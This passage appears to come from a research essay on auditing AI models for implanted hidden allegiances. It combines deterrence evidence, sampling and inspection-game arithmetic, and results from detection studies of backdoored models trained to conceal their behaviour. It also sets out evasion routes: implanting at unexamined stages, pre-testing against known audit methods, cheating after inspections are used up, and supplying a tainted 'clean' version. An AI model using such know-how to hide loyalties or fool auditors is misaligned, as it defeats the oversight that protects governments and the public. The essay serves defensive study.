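But people who respond to a warning may not have weighed the risks. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, wrote to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay to test whether they weigh the risks as the theory assumes. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, firms tended to pay more once they faced a possible audit, whatever its probability or the penalty. In a laboratory study, Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa (2026), in *Nudging Tax Compliance*, found that a short reminder made people about 16 percentage points less likely to evade tax,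 although the audit risk stayed the same. The reminder had no detectable effect on how much the remaining evaders hid. A warning might similarly deter someone who is only considering implanting an allegiance, but not someone who is set on it.

### Certainty and severity

The evidence is mixed on whether a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment in practice, as it does in the formula. Rauhut's harsh penalty reduced theft, but he and Junker point out that research on actual crime finds no consistent effect of heavier punishment. In Uruguay, firms did not seem to react to either the probability or the penalty.

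Avis and colleagues used their Brazilian data to model how mayors decide, and then simulated policy changes. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the probability of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot stand again, and by 14.6% among first-term mayors, whom voters can also punish. Certainty and severity therefore have about the same effect on mayors who face only legal penalties. These results come from a model, however, and no one in Brazil has tested them by randomising penalties.

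The field studies suggest more clearly that what happens between the audit and the penalty matters. In Java, an audit was certain but proof was scarce, and much of the theft continued. In Brazil, an audit risk of only 25% reduced corruption where the paperwork could prove it. Olken thinks audits and punishments may make each other more effective, because his audits worked best on officials who would soon face an election.

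Danish taxpayers rarely evade tax when detection is almost certain. Employers, banks and pension funds report about 95% of income to the tax authority, whose computers compare these reports with tax returns. The audits found that people evaded tax on only 0.3% of this income, but on 37% of the income that they alone reported. The researchers did not randomise who reports what, so other differences between the two kinds of income may have contributed. But the gap is large, and it also appeared among the self-employed, who hid less than 1% of the earnings that someone else had reported.

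### Would implanters respond in the same way?

The violations in these studies were common, brought modest gains and were mostly easy to recognise once someone looked, whereas hidden allegiances are probably rare, could bring enormous gains and may be very hard to recognise.

These results are hard to apply mainly because hidden allegiances are hard to recognise. If a model inserts the same security flaw whenever a password appears, an auditor who finds this can demonstrate it to a court, as with a forged invoice. A model that slants its advice in its principal's favour is more like the Brazilian clinics, because the auditor may be suspicious but the developer can offer an innocent explanation. The Brazilian results suggest that additional audits would deter very little in such cases.

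Better records could make it possible to prove more hidden allegiances. Brazilian purchasing officials left evidence because the law made them document each step, and a law could likewise make AI developers document their training data and every change to a model's weights. But a dishonest leadership could falsify its own records. The Danish results suggest also collecting records from parties with less reason to lie, such as the companies that sell training data or rent out computing power.

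Because hidden allegiances are rare, potential implanters would also have few chances to learn that audits work. Brazilian mayors heard on the radio when auditors caught their neighbours. An AI auditor might examine models for years and find nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether nobody had implanted an allegiance or the audits could not detect one. The auditor would have to show its ability another way, for example by publicly finding allegiances that researchers had planted as a test.

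An implanter might also adapt to an audit that covers only the finished model by introducing the allegiance at a stage that nobody examines. The Javanese officials in Olken's study seem to have adapted in a similar way, turning from stealing gravel to hiring relatives. Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that corruption in Brazil had shifted to money that the federal auditors do not check or to later years.

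In Java, about $2,500 went missing per village where an audit was not certain, and public shame or a lost election could outweigh a gain of that size. Nobody in these studies stood to gain lasting influence over a government, so the studies provide no direct evidence about how people behave when they do. A company's leaders would presumably think harder about a crime on that scale than volunteers do about 5 points, and might therefore behave more as the theory predicts. If so, they would be easier to deter when the odds were clearly against them, but also quicker to exploit an auditor whose threat was weak.

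The effects were also partial. Cutting theft from road budgets by 30% is a success because every dollar saved is worth having. But if audits stopped 30% of the people who would otherwise implant an allegiance, the rest would still go ahead, and a single disloyal model could be in use across a whole government.

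## How many audits are needed when there are many models to check?

A regulator of AI developers would have too many models to examine them all thoroughly, since each would have several versions and new models would keep arriving. How many it has to examine depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what developers can work out about its plans.

### Finding one bad item among many

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. A fuel plant holds many containers of uranium, and a government that wanted to divert material to a bomb would have to take it from some of them. To detect diversion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures a random sample of the containers.

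Suppose that *r* of *N* items are tainted and the inspector examines *n* items at random. Any one tainted item escapes with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. An inspector who accepts a probability β of missing them all must therefore examine about

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

items. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, describe how the IAEA uses this formula for thefts that take a large part of an item. With 100 items, five of them tainted, and a 10% chance of missing all five, the answer is 37.

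The formula slightly overstates the number of items to check, because each tainted item the sample misses makes it slightly more likely to include the next one. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the excess is at most three items in the cases that matter to nuclear inspectors. Inspectors have used the formula on hand-held calculators since the early 1990s.

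Here is the number of items to examine for a 90% chance of finding at least one that is tainted:

| Items in total | One tainted | Five tainted | 5% tainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 37 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 370 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 3,691 | 46 |

If a fixed share of the models is tainted, a few dozen audits are enough however many models there are. If only one is tainted, the inspector has to audit 90% of them to have a 90% chance of finding it.

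For an AI developer, an item could be a document in the training data, a batch of examples from a supplier, a version of the model made for one customer, or a copy running on a particular server. Sampling works best on data, because poisoning usually takes many documents. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If a supplier hid that many among ten million, an auditor who read about 92,000 would have a 90% chance of reading at least one. The auditor would also have to recognise it, and an example that subtly favours the principal may look harmless on its own.

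Running copies are harder to check by sampling, because an implanter might want only one disloyal copy, in one ministry, and the sample would then have to include nearly every copy. That is practical only if each check takes very little effort, such as an automatic comparison between the copy's weights and the weights that passed the audit.

Implanters can also choose how widely to spread their tampering. A thief at a nuclear fuel plant can empty a few containers or take a little from many, and the IAEA uses more precise measurements to look for the smaller discrepancies. Similarly, a supplier could sell a few blatant examples or thousands of slightly slanted ones. A sample is more likely to include the slanted ones, but the auditor is less likely to notice anything odd about them.

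Random sampling also depends on a complete list of models. If a developer leaves the disloyal version off the list, no sample drawn from it can include that version. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, similarly warned that the inspected side might tamper with the collection from which an inspector draws.

So far we have assumed that examining a tainted item always reveals the taint. If it does so only with probability *d*, the auditor must examine about 1/*d* times as many items. At *d* = 0.5, the auditor needs 74 checks instead of 37. At *d* = 0.3, auditing all 100 items once would still miss all five tainted ones 17% of the time.

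An auditor with a fixed budget might do better to examine fewer models more thoroughly. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two parties. The inspector should put all its effort into one party, chosen at random, if extra effort brings increasing returns, and divide its effort if returns diminish. Suppose an auditor has twenty days to check two models from different developers, and ten days' work on a model finds 40% of hidden allegiances. If twenty days' work on one model would find 90%, choosing a model at random gives each developer a 45% risk of detection, compared with 40% if the auditor divides its time equally. If twenty days would find only 60%, choosing one at random reduces the risk to 30%, so dividing the time is better.

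Deterrence takes far fewer checks than reliable detection. Suppose again that checking a tainted item always reveals the taint, that punishment always follows, and that the implanter needs all five tainted items. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the deterrence threshold *T* is 9.1%, and checking two of the 100 items reaches it. If the penalty equals the gain, 13 checks are needed.

### Auditing the same model again

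A second audit might find an allegiance that the first one missed. If each audit finds it with probability *d*, independently of the others, then all *m* audits miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*m*. This probability soon becomes small as *m* grows, even if *d* is low.

But some allegiances may be of a kind that no available method can find, however often the auditor tries. The probability of this is the shared blind spot, κ, and *d* now refers only to the allegiances outside it. Detection may not lead to punishment either, so the sanction probability, σ, also matters. The chance that *m* audits lead to punishment is:

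σ(1 − κ)(1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*)

Implanting stops paying when this reaches *T*, which requires:

*m* ≥ ln(1 − *T*/(σ(1 − κ))) / ln(1 − *d*)

Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.8 and κ is 0.1. The table shows how many audits of one model would then deter an implanter:

| Penalty | Threshold *T* | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 4*G* | 20% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| *L* = *G* | 50% | 24 | 6 | 2 |
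| *L* = *G*/2 | 66.7% | 51 | 12 | 4 |
| *L* = *G*/4 | 80% | none | none | none |

In the last row, no number of audits is enough. As *m* grows, the chance of punishment approaches σ(1 − κ), which is 72% here, but never reaches it. With *d* at 0.2, ten audits bring the chance to 64% and twenty to 71%. If *T* is at or above this ceiling, the auditor has to raise the ceiling or the penalty. Raising σ from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling to 81%, and twenty audits would then just deter an implanter who stands to lose only a quarter as much as they would gain.

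Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. If an audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models, six independent audits will flag 26% of them at least once. A regulator that audits repeatedly therefore has even more reason to confirm a finding before it punishes anyone.

The formula assumes that audits are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose two audit methods each find 20% of allegiances on the first attempt. The first tries a new random selection of questions each time, so six attempts would find 74%. The second only ever finds the crudest fifth of allegiances, so six attempts would still find 20%. Because the two methods have the same results after one audit, researchers would have to plant allegiances in test models and audit the same models several times to distinguish them.

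In practice, most methods are probably somewhere in between. An auditor who converses with a model can ask new questions in the second audit, which helps if a fairly common type of situation triggers the allegiance, but hardly helps if the trigger is a long random password.

A second audit adds more if it uses a different method from the first. The IAEA combines three kinds of measurement, and Lee and colleagues explain that it multiplies each one's chance of a miss to get the overall chance. An AI auditor could likewise question the model, inspect its internal workings and read the training records. If each method missed half of all hidden allegiances, and the misses were independent, the three together would miss an eighth.

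An implanter has an incentive to make the methods' misses correlated. Someone who knows all three methods can look for an allegiance that evades them all, testing candidates in private before choosing one. So κ depends partly on who the implanter is. It may be small for an intern with a grudge and large for a company's leaders, who can find out how the auditors work. If κ were 0.4, the ceiling would fall to 48%, and no number of audits would deter an implanter whose penalty equals the gain. Keeping some methods secret, or introducing new ones after a model's weights are fixed, would make this preparation harder.

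### When developers can count the inspections

Audits of the same company usually take place over months or years, and the company knows about most of them. Dresher studied an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of opportunities to cheat. Von Stengel analysed a more general version.

Suppose that a developer could run a disloyal model in January or February, and that an auditor can inspect only once but is certain to find the allegiance if the model is running at the time. If the auditor comes in January, the developer can safely run the disloyal model in February. If January passes without an inspection, the developer knows that it will come in February and stays honest then.

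Let *p* be the probability of a January inspection. Cheating in January earns the developer (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Waiting earns *pG*, because the developer can cheat safely in February if the inspection is over. The two are equal when *p* is *G*/(2*G* + *L*). If the penalty *L* equals the gain *G*, this probability is a third, and the developer expects to make *G*/3 either way. The auditor cannot do better, because raising *p* makes waiting more profitable and lowering it does the same for cheating in January.

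For *n* periods and *m* inspections, let *b* be the penalty divided by the gain, and let C(*n*, *i*) be the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. The developer's expected gain, as a share of *G*, is:

C(*n* − 1, *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*)*b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*

With three inspections in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain, this is 0.55. Six inspections reduce it to 0.18, while three inspections with a penalty of ten times the gain reduce it to 0.05. A single inspection with the heavier penalty leaves it at 0.5. In that case, the auditor should inspect with probability 1/22 in each of the first eleven months and save the inspection for December half the time. If the auditor never saved it, the developer would know in December that no inspection was left.

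A developer may want to cheat more than once. With three inspections and a penalty equal to the gain, a developer willing to cheat up to three times, for the same gain each time, can expect 1.23*G* in total. Von Stengel proves that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain, the auditor's best schedule is the same however many times the developer intends to cheat. An auditor can therefore use the same schedule without knowing whether earlier uninspected versions were disloyal.

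Commitment changes when the developer cheats, but not how much it expects to gain. If the auditor commits to the same probabilities, the developer is indifferent each month between cheating and waiting. As in the single-round game, the only stable response is honesty, so the developer behaves while inspections remain and cheats once they are used up. The figure of 0.55 is then the probability that the auditor uses its third inspection before December. The auditor never catches a violation, and a regulator that looked only at its own results would see a perfect record.

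*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) shows that seeing the inspections helps the violator. If a developer had to choose its month without knowing whether the auditor had already come, its expected gain, as a share of *G*, would be 1 − (1 + *b*)*m*/*n*. With six inspections and a penalty equal to the gain, this is zero, compared with 0.18 when the developer can see the inspections. With three inspections and the heavier penalty, it is well below zero, so the developer would stay honest. An AI auditor could hide some black-box audits by posing as an ordinary customer, but it could not hide a white-box audit because the developer has to provide access.

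A fixed quota deters even less when inspections can miss violations. Avenhaus and Krieger find that if *d* is below *T*, the violator is certain to cheat at some point and expects to gain 1 − *d*(1 + *b*)*m*/*n*. With *d* at 0.3 and a penalty equal to the gain, three inspections in twelve months leave an expected gain of 0.85*G*, and even monthly inspections leave 0.4*G*. If *d* is above *T*, the violator sometimes stays honest, but no inspection plan can guarantee honesty when the quota is smaller than the number of periods.

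These games assume that an inspection can reveal a violation only while it is happening. That assumption fits a developer who secretly switches between a loyal and a disloyal model, or who adds a hidden instruction for a few weeks. It fits less well when the allegiance is in the weights of a model that stays in use, since an auditor who misses it in March can still find it in June.

### A random rate instead of a quota

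A fixed quota of audits fails because it can run out. If the auditor instead decides at random each month whether to inspect, with the same probability each time and no limit on the total, the developer learns nothing useful from past inspections and has no safe month to wait for.

The monthly probability has to be *T*/*d*, the same rate that deters in a single round, and which Kolokoltsov and colleagues also give for an inspector who catches only some violations. Over *n* months the auditor should expect to carry out *nT*/*d* audits. The table compares this with a fixed quota over twelve months, assuming that every inspection finds a violation that is under way:

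| Penalty | Fixed quota | Developer's expected gain under the quota | Average number of audits for full deterrence at a random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = *G* | 3 | 0.55*G* | 6 |
| *L* = *G* | 6 | 0.18*G* | 6 |
| *L* = 10*G* | 3 | 0.05*G* | 1.1 |

When the penalty is ten times the gain, random audits averaging about one a year deter completely, whereas a quota of three does not. If *d* were 0.5 instead of 1, random audits would have to average 2.2 a year. These figures are minimums and assume that the auditor is bound to the rate.

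The drawback is an unpredictable workload. If a developer has a one in eleven chance of being audited each month, it has a 32% chance of going a year without an audit and a 9% chance of having three or more. This unpredictability matters less to a regulator with many developers to check. With 50 developers, it would expect about 55 audits a year and would usually carry out between 41 and 68, so it could plan its staffing but would need a reserve for busy years. If the money ran out in October, the budget would in effect set a quota on that year's audits.

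Long gaps between audits can also undermine the threat. Suppose a developer starts out 90% sure that the regulator is drawing lots as promised, with a 10% suspicion that it can't audit anyone. After one year without an audit, the developer should be only 74% sure, and after two years 48%. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) analyses a similar situation, in which a firm cannot tell whether an inspector is unwilling to audit or unable to. A run of missed audits can lead every calculating firm to break the rules, even if every inspector who is able to work is trying as hard as possible. More willingness to audit doesn't solve this, because the firms doubt the inspector's capacity.

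A public draw, with proof that the audits took place, would reduce such doubts, because developers who were not selected would see that others had been.

### Surprise visits or fixed dates

Many real inspections take place on publicly known dates. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) ask when this makes sense. In their model, a firm's quality changes over time with chance and its own effort, and customers pay according to its reputation. A regulator can pay to inspect the firm and publish the result. The regulator chooses in advance a timetable that gives the firm a reason to make its best effort throughout.

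If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same probability at every moment. A firm that knows the date can make an effort just beforehand and relax afterwards. The researchers call this window dressing and give the example of a restaurant kitchen that cleans up for an expected inspection. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to reveal much. American aircraft, for example, have certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

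When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the others to a pool from which it picks firms to inspect at random. An AI regulator could easily keep one list of firms on holiday and another of firms in the pool.

The case for a holiday, however, rests on this model's assumption that quality changes gradually, and a developer can replace a loyal AI model with a disloyal one in an afternoon. If the developer knew that nobody would return for six months, it could make the swap the day after an audit. The regulator could still leave a gap between thorough audits, since repeating one a week later would probably miss the same things, but it would need quick, random checks that the developer was still using the audited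 weights.

Surprise matters much less if cheating leaves lasting evidence, because a developer who can't remove it faces the same risk whether or not the date of the next audit is known. The law could require developers to keep a sealed copy of every version they put into use, along with a record of when and where each one ran. Auditors could then examine last year's models as well as the current one, so a developer who cheated after this year's inspections could still be caught next year. A developer could keep a version out of the archive, but random checks of running copies could reveal any that were missing.

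Regular audit dates have another advantage when a developer may discover a problem itself. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a firm that can fall out of compliance by chance, despite its efforts, and can choose whether to report it. The inspector achieves the most compliance by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while the firm is reporting a problem. A developer whose supplier has sold it poisoned data is in a similar position, because it did not choose the violation, it may find out before the auditor does, and the regulator would like it to report the problem.

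The regulator usually won't know beforehand whether a developer's leaders might implant a hidden allegiance or be the victims of one. It could audit every new model thoroughly at a known stage, be lenient with a developer who reports a problem before that stage, and check running copies and archived versions at random for as long as the model is in use.

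## How likely is one audit to find a hidden allegiance?

The examples so far have used assumed values for the detection probability, *d*. Nobody can measure it on real cases because the public record contains no proven ones. Researchers instead build models with hidden behaviours and count how often auditors find them. Detection rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on what the auditors can see, what they already suspect and how hard the researchers worked to hide the behaviour.

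### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger ran the closest test, using models that encourage violence on one politician's behalf when a user already holds extreme views. They tried five kinds of scripted test on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the simplest, they asked the model whom it served. In two others, they wrote the first words of a confession, either in the model's reply or in a supposedly private notepad, and had the model finish the sentence. In the fourth, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain text about an assistant with a secret loyalty. In the fifth, the model wrote both sides of the conversation, in effect questioning itself.

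Each test used ten prompts, with three answers to each, so every combination of model, test and level of knowledge produced 30 answers. The table shows how often the answers revealed the allegiance:

| What the auditor knows | Best result for one test on one model | All five tests together, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
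| The condition that triggers this one | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% | 3–6% |
| Both | 33% | 5–17% |

Knowing the trigger condition alone did not help, but knowing the politician's name helped a little. Lamerton and Roger don't count the last row as a real audit, because an auditor who knows both facts is only confirming them.

Zero out of 30 is still compatible with a true rate of around 10%. If each answer had a 10% chance of revealing the allegiance, all 30 would fail to reveal it about 4% of the time. Pooling the five tests gives zero out of 150, which lowers the upper limit on the rate to about 2%. The real limits are probably somewhat higher, since an auditor learns less from three answers to the same prompt than from answers to three different prompts.

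These percentages count individual answers, while *d* concerns whole audits. An auditor who asked the 7-billion-parameter model all 30 direct questions naming the politician would have received five revealing answers. But the auditor might not have recognised them, because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties that nobody trained into them. Across all the models in the study, an AI judge with a full description of the real allegiance flagged 106 answers. Lamerton and Roger read them and found that only 71 were genuine, a check that an auditor who didn't know the real allegiance could not make.

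Lamerton and Roger ran the same tests on three unmodified models to check for false confessions and, after checking by hand, found none. The results were less clear with Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model acts out long scenarios with another and a judge model scores the transcripts. They ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level of auditor knowledge. The scores did not reliably separate loyal models from unmodified ones until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Even then, the three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, while the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

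A model that will encourage any extremist appears loyal to whichever politician the auditor names. To separate loyalty from general recklessness, Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the one it was loyal to. The scripted tests drew revealing answers 18% of the time for the real politician and 4–8% for the others. But when Petri had only the names, and not the condition that triggers the loyalty, the real politician did not stand out. An auditor with a list of suspects can therefore compare them, but may learn nothing without also guessing the condition.

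### A wider range of hidden behaviours

Lamerton and Roger studied one narrow allegiance. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, which ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Their auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic. It could chat with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with every tool. These are some of the results:

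| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

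The best tool's 58% success rate comes mainly from models that learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. It succeeded 87% of the time on the easiest group of these. Audits succeeded only 22% of the time on average against models that learned from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. No tool beat plain chat on these models by more than about two percentage points. An implanter can choose the training method, so 22% is a better guide than 58% to an audit's chance of catching a careful one.

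Even the 22% figure overstates how useful the audit would be to a regulator, who could hardly punish a developer on the strength of ten accusations when at least nine are false. The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model, since every model in the main test had a hidden behaviour. On the other hand, the figure may be too low, because the agent was a small model with a limited budget and often failed to see the significance of good evidence. For example, one white-box tool showed activity related to competitive programming inside a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor would probably make better use of the same tools.

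Detection rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. In one group of models, the chat-only agent found a bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts, while agents with certain other tools found it 14 or 15 times. This supports the earlier point that a second audit adds more if it uses a different method.

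### Using the weights

Banerjee and Aarne consider conversation alone unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors and recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. The AuditBench results give only modest support for white-box tools, which raised the agent's success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models but lowered it by about four points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Those tools mostly examined the suspect model by itself. Several other methods published in 2026, which compare the suspect model with a clean earlier version, have done better.

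In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small models a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. To expose it, they attached a small add-on to the clean model and trained the add-on to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it copies the most consistent one and exaggerates it. One suspect model mentioned Fanta only when asked about drinks, but the clean model with the add-on also mentioned it elsewhere. The success rate of Petri, an automated auditor, rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta, over 30 sessions each. A second automated auditor's success rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

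The researchers had instructed Petri to look for a preference, which is a large hint. Talaei and colleagues also attribute part of their success to a technical similarity between the add-on and the method they used to implant the preference. They report similar results in some other settings, but larger add-ons of a different design worked much worse.

Another approach is to make the model describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each model describe its own. On the AuditBench models, which were not used to train the add-on, an agent using it succeeded in 59% of audits. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected a training fault in some of these models, so the 59% is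 not directly comparable with their 58%.

The method's weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues report that the add-on often attributes behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers about models that were underperforming on purpose and 16% of answers about models that weren't. With another model, which had learned to exploit errors in automated grading, it identified 16 of 52 quirks but never the objective behind them. An auditor with similar results might see a model favour several companies without discovering that one person owns them all.

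*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets only a small share of the trainable parameters change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it more readily than a clean one. This difference disappears if too few parameters can change, because neither model learns anything, or if all of them can, because both learn the behaviour.

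Kane and colleagues built five models whose bad behaviour appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of questioning attack failed to tell these models from clean counterparts, but the new method distinguished all five. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they derive from, even though the examples it used were only related to the hidden behaviour. But the researchers chose those seven because the models showed their behaviour clearly, and they haven't tried the method in a realistic audit. The auditor must also still guess roughly what the hidden behaviour is.

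Some detectors look only at how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports one that at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate, a routine setting. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. But zero false alarms in only six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes another weight-based signal that responds to any edit of a certain mathematical form, including much innocent fine-tuning.

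Most of these comparisons depend on a clean version of the model. Shenoy and colleagues tested what happens without one. When two hidden behaviours were introduced after the version used to train their add-on, the add-on described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When that version already had the behaviours, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A company can usually supply a clean earlier version if an employee tampered with the last stage of training. If its leaders implanted the allegiance, they could have done so earlier and could hand over an "original" that also has it.

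### Reading the training data

The most encouraging result for auditors involved training data. In 2025, Anthropic staged a blind exercise, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe. One group trained a model on invented reports that automated graders reward certain quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and taught it to display those quirks while hiding the reason. Four teams then looked for the cause:

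| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found it | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found it | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but barred from one white-box tool | Found it | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Failed | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented reports, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in one of their data sets. The third team never used its access to the weights. It wrote the openings of replies for the model to complete, and the completions mentioned graders and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. Questioning the model was much more useful to a team that could also search the data for what came up in the replies.

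Three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. Marks and colleagues also warn that the data may have made the task unrealistically easy, because it stated the key facts outright. A competent developer hiding an allegiance would avoid that and might remove the incriminating examples before the audit.

Lamerton and Roger tried reading the data without any suspicion to guide the search. They mixed the examples that create the allegiance into ordinary conversations at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how worrying each was, from 1 to 5. These are the conversations that received a 5:

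| Share of examples that create the allegiance | Rated 5 | Of these, from the harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are so small that five out of seven is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to 92%, and one out of three with 6% to 79%. They also measure the proportion of alarms that were right, not the proportion of harmful examples the monitor caught. The samples should have contained about twelve, six and three harmful examples, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them.

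In a sample of 100 conversations, even one flag is enough to start an investigation, as Lamerton and Roger conclude. But the monitor also gave a 5 to two innocent conversations in each sample, or about 2%. If a supplier hid 250 harmful documents among ten million, as in the earlier example, a monitor with the same rates would flag about 100 of them along with 200,000 innocent ones. Investigators would have to read about 2,000 documents for each harmful one they found. The harmful conversations in Lamerton and Roger's test also openly encouraged political violence. Talaei and colleagues implanted preferences using text on unrelated subjects that never mentioned owls or Fanta, and no human or AI reader would find anything in it to flag.

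### The size of the search

Since a name helps, an auditor might simply try every plausible principal under every plausible condition. With *A* principals, *C* conditions and *r* conversations for each pair, the search takes *A* × *C* × *r* conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest a budget of about 20 conversations per pair. The table uses the earlier estimate of 25 high-priority principals and up to 2,000 further insiders, with illustrative numbers of conditions:

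| Principals | Conditions | Pairs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 200 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,025 | 200 | 405,000 | 8.1 million |

Lamerton and Roger say a brute-force search would be prohibitive even over a moderately broad set of possibilities. That may be too pessimistic for the 25 main suspects. At a dollar per conversation, the first search would cost $10,000, the second $100,000, and the third about $8 million. The first two amounts are small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

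False leads are a bigger problem than money. If 5% of innocent pairs look suspicious by chance, the second search produces about 250 false leads, each of which needs a retest. Twenty conversations are also too few when the signal is weak. An auditor needs about 110 answers per name for an 80% chance of telling a rate of 18% from one of 6%, which is roughly the gap Lamerton and Roger found between the real politician and the others. The search also finds nothing if the true condition isn't on the list, and an auditor who can list most of the people worth serving still can't list every situation in which a model might serve them.

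An auditor with more access can narrow the search first. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested this on 108 models poisoned to misbehave on one of 141 kinds of task. The method compares the probabilities that the suspect model and its clean base give to each possible next word, picks the three tasks where they differ most suspiciously, and examines only those. It detected the poisoning in 64 models when the auditor already knew the right task, and correctly reported 56 when it had to find the task as well. Having to find the task reduced the count by only eight. The larger problem was that 44 models looked clean even when the auditor knew where to look.

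The fine-tuning method of Kane and colleagues could shrink the search further, because it removes the conditions. An auditor could prepare examples of a model favouring each of 25 principals in ten different ways and run 250 comparisons. Kane and colleagues did not test the method on loyalty to a named person. The closest case they tried was a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, which the method distinguished from its clean counterpart.

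### Do defenders have the advantage?

Some features of hidden allegiances help the auditor, and defenders of auditing argue that these make an allegiance easier to find than a harmful goal a model develops by accident. One is the short list of principals. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that an implanter has to interfere with a training process that the defenders control, which leaves traces in logs, data and weights. A loyal model may also need to recognise its principal, so an auditor could impersonate that person and see how the model responds. Defenders can also practise by implanting allegiances themselves and learning what they look like. Because one person is unlikely to compromise every company, models from different companies could check each other's work.

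The evidence partly supports this. The auditing game supports the point about traces, since every successful team located the data responsible. Practice also helps. Shenoy and colleagues built their add-on from models with known behaviours, and it carried over to unfamiliar ones. But practice helps most when the defenders have practised on the implanter's method. The best AuditBench tool was excellent on models trained on documents, but barely better than chat on the most resistant models trained on conversations.

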